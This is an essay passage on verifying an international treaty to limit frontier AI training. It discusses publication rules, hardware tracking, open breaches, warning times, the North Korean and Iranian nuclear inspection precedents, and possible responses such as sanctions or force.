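MIRI discusses a limited version of the idea, a closely supervised "shadow" project. It would have only as many chips as a secret project might have, so governments could see how far such a project could have got. This would replace guesses about g with measurements. But Scher has mixed feelings about it, because the shadow project might make the dangerous discoveries itself.

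### Objections to publishing the research

Plan A's publication rule drew some of the strongest criticism. One reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that under the rule the algorithm would then be available to everyone. He wanted AI research treated more like radar or nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and penalties for sharing results.

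Another participant asked how this would help if the American and Chinese governments could both see the secret research. Each could run the efficient algorithm on its hidden chips without the other knowing. Secrecy would still keep the algorithm away from everyone else, and it would probably slow research by preventing scientists from building on each other's work. But one author worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was.

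Requiring AI companies to publish their research might not slow it much either. Scientists like to publish, so the requirement could attract talented people to those companies. A member of the team conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

A different critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that made its AI seem slightly smarter. By the time American officials had discussed the paper with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States would have copied the technique. In the model, halving the rate of progress would reduce g from 3 to 1.73, and a hidden stock losing 10% of its chips annually would still become 56% more capable each year.

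He would instead destroy many of the existing chips, along with the fabs and lithography machines. Governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. He estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. This would bring P close to zero and probably reduce g too, because there would be fewer chips for experiments. But it would leave the chips that somebody had already hidden. The critic thought that spies would probably find a secret project, and that most of the chips would have worn out after about five years.

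### When would the hardware become untrackable?

Dangerous AI might eventually need so little computing that tracking specialised chips no longer helps. Alexander expects this to take longer than a secret project would. He suggests an agreement would have to achieve its purpose "before a few decades are up", because by then a university's computers might be enough.

Ordinary phones and laptops are another possible source of computing. A follow-up essay on the same blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly gather that many. Plan A would cap production of consumer devices, or require them to use chips that can't train AI, if production were on track to reach about twice its current level. At current growth rates, that would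 happen in the mid-2030s.

Better algorithms could make the problem urgent sooner. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor (g) of only 1.5 a year, training a model as capable as today's best would need less than 0.2% of today's devices after ten years. With g at 3, it would need less than 0.0002%. With g at 1.5, 21 months of better algorithms would in effect add as much computing power as doubling the number of devices. A rule based on a doubling of device production therefore tracks the slower of the two changes. One reader of Plan A proposed that the plan's main warning sign should be how much computing advanced AI needs.

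## What can verification do once a state breaks the limit openly?

A state could announce that it is leaving the agreement, send the inspectors home and start a forbidden training run in a data centre the inspectors know well. The Verifier would then have nothing to detect. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a US study, set aside the equivalent nuclear case because an open breach gives timely warning, which is the purpose of monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten also stop at detection and don't specify a response. But a warning helps only if other governments have time to act on it and some way to stop the training run.

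### How much warning?

If a state took over a declared site with 100,000 H100s, the site would reach even the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about four months at the computing rate Scher and colleagues use. Their draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In those five days, the site could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 43 times the draft's cap. An open breach would make the explanation unnecessary, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

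A state that first had to build a data centre would give more warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and its finding that the quickest frontier build so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties had destroyed existing chips and dismantled the supply chain. They would still keep the chips for permitted work, and they expect strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

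The warning time may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop advancing AI, one six months behind the other. If the country behind resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. It needs 8.6 months if it resumes after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The time falls because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries comply.

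To stay ahead, the leader must detect the breach and restart its own work within that time. Taking ten months to discover a secret breach would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it. If the breach is open, the leader has the whole period to respond.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and a treaty that capped chip production would presumably slow the decline. In the main example, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first if it waits until the pause ends after three years. Being overtaken for a while is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

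### What still works after the inspectors leave

Offline licences would still expire even if no inspectors were present, but the chips could do a great deal of forbidden work before then. The state could also use all its chip laboratories to attack the locks openly, and it may have begun the research years earlier.

Scher and colleagues mention two other options. The United States and China could install kill switches inside each other's clusters, or members could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty. Keeping the chips abroad is more reliable because the owner could block a kill switch's signal. However, a government might not want its AI services to depend on a foreign host.

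Cutting off foreign parts and servicing would work more slowly. SemiAnalysis estimates that it could cripple China's chip factories within months. But chips already in a data centre need much less support, and the state could stockpile spare parts before it left or take parts from some servers to repair others. If 10% of the chips failed each year, 90% would still work a year later. An embargo would therefore do more to limit the state's next cluster than to stop its current training run.

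Satellites might still detect new construction, and intelligence agencies might learn from an informant how the project was going, but a photograph of a working data centre wouldn't show how much of the training was complete.

Most of the other checks depend on the owner's cooperation:

- The owner can unplug network taps and power sensors, or feed them false data.
- It can remove cameras and break seals without caring who notices.
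- Re-execution stops when the owner no longer supplies its records or admits anyone to the trusted cluster.
- Chips can stop answering location checks and requests for attestation.

Other governments could still use the last chip counts and workload records to estimate how quickly the state might finish a dangerous model.

### Chips the state made itself

Refusing to renew a licence affects only chips that need one. A state with its own chip industry can make chips without a lock once it has left the treaty. Chips it made earlier, under inspection, might need licences signed by other governments. But the state's own engineers designed those chips and may hold the keys that sign their firmware, so they would be unusually well placed to bypass the lock.

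An embargo on finished chips would not affect these supplies either. An embargo on chipmaking tools and memory would, but only until the state replaced them with its own. At China's estimated production rate for 2026, a month's output would add almost as much computing power as the site with 100,000 H100s, although part of that output depends on foreign memory. Home-made chips could be confiscated only if the state had already sent them abroad.

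### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspections began in 1992 and soon suggested that it had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The following year, it froze its main nuclear facilities under a deal with the United States, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The spent fuel from its reactor, which the CIA thought contained enough plutonium for several weapons, also stayed in the country.

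The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied having said so. A US-led consortium then suspended oil deliveries. Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, describes what followed:

- On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities.
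- Between 22 and 24 December, it cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment.
- On 27 December, it ordered the inspectors out, and they left four days later.
- On 10 January 2003, it announced its immediate withdrawal from the treaty, which requires three months' notice.

Other governments condemned the decision but disagreed about how to respond. South Korea's president opposed sanctions, and Russia and China wanted talks. The United States at first refused to meet North Korea, then said it would talk but not negotiate. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions (International Peace Institute, 2010).

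The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 but still finds some new facilities there. In 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at the Yongbyon complex by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that an extension to the older plant was built between mid-September and late October.

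At least three years passed between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and its first nuclear test, so other governments had plenty of warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences weren't severe enough to stop North Korea. The freeze had also left it with the fuel it needed. Scher and colleagues' draft would similarly leave a departing state's chips on its territory until the state gave them up.

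### Iran's missing records

Iran has reduced IAEA monitoring in stages while remaining in the treaty. In June 2022, the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. A day later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran had begun removing 27 cameras (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*).

Among other things, the cameras watched Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* quotes Grossi's warning that inspectors had three or four weeks before they lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had and where it was. The IAEA (2025) later confirmed that it had lost this record for centrifuges, some of their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and couldn't restore it.

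Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites and Iran shut the inspectors out. An agreement reached in Cairo was meant to provide new information about the uranium, but Iran declared it terminated that November, according to the IAEA (2026). A second war began in February 2026.

By November 2026, the IAEA still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

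A gap in monitoring would cause similar trouble for a chip treaty. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips when inspectors leave and 90,000 when they return a year later. The missing 10,000 might have failed, or the state might have moved them to a secret cluster, and cameras installed after the inspectors return couldn't show which had happened.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips give off no such signal. But radiation is of limited help in finding hidden material. The National Research Council explains that radiation is easy to shield and that detectors work only within about 100 metres, while a house-sized building could hold enough material for hundreds of weapons. A working cluster of 100,000 H100s would be easier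 to find because it would draw more than 125 megawatts.

Radiation is more useful once inspectors are inside a building, because it helps them identify the material there. They can't examine a chip in the same way to tell what its owner has used it for.

Software is also much easier to copy. A government that seizes a rival's plutonium has taken it away, but destroying a data centre doesn't affect copies of a model stored elsewhere. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a training run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. An open breach at least reveals the danger before training is complete, unless the state has already done most of the work in secret.

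### Inspections that reveal too much

More intrusive inspections might give earlier warning, but states have reasons to resist them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to show that a state is complying can also expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit later. An agreement needs enough access for the other side to trust it, but not so much that the inspected state would be safer without one.

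In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Partly because of this disagreement, the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

Daley applies the argument to AI. Inspectors checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a company trains its best models. Missile silos are easier to inspect because they are distinctive and separate from civilian industry. Biological laboratories are harder to inspect because the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI clusters in between. They are large and visible, but businesses, armies and intelligence agencies may share the same chips.

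Iran already accuses the United States and Israel of using IAEA inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and military action has twice followed the agency's findings since mid-2025. That doesn't show that inspectors supplied the targets. But a state considering a treaty that permits attacks on data centres would know that its own declaration listed their locations.

Methods such as hashes and zero-knowledge proofs can limit what inspectors learn about the work itself. Daley wants every monitoring channel to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of confidential information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty between rival states.

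Reports that look harmless could still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and future AI might extract more information from old records. Cryptography also can't hide a building's location from inspectors who have to visit it. States may accept disclosing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The political harm from monitoring could still prevent an agreement. In Gan's example, both countries have enough reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If exposing secrets did each government an equal amount of harm, the total would double and the example would support no agreement.

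### Sanctions, force or a return to the race

Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. These would suit a late declaration or an unexplained broken seal. But a state that has expelled the inspectors won't accept stricter inspections, and it might finish training a model before trade sanctions had much effect. The threat of sanctions could still deter a state that depends heavily on foreign trade.

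Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but their draft permits force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action would have to be proportionate and end once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

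A state that left the treaty would still face the threat of force. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. North Korea ignored a shorter notice period, so a departing state might give no warning. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 strikes on Iran.

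Such actions risk war. Scher and colleagues recognise that they could escalate, and both of the treaty's leading members have nuclear weapons. A state that had already broken its promise to limit AI might retaliate despite having promised not to. It might also doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear war to stop one training run.

One reader of MIRI's proposal questioned whether it could stop even a drug cartel, which would have plenty of money and be hard to defeat permanently. A team member replied that governments could try to deny cartels both chips and the few people who know how to build frontier AI, as they do with other dangerous weapons.

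The strikes on Iran damaged known nuclear facilities but left the IAEA unable to account for the uranium. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that satellites were no substitute for access on the ground, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Bombing a large AI cluster could similarly stop its current work, but it wouldn't destroy chips that the state had moved elsewhere, and the state would have little reason to let inspectors back in.

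Other governments could instead respond by restarting their own AI development, as in Gan's model. A threat to do so is credible only if racing is better for them than waiting while the violator advances. Racing is better in the model's main example, where restarting recovers 1.2 units of strategic value and adds 0.8 units of spending and risk. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If that chance rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, waiting would be better. Governments that most feared superintelligence would therefore be the least likely to carry out a threat to race, and might see force as the only workable response.
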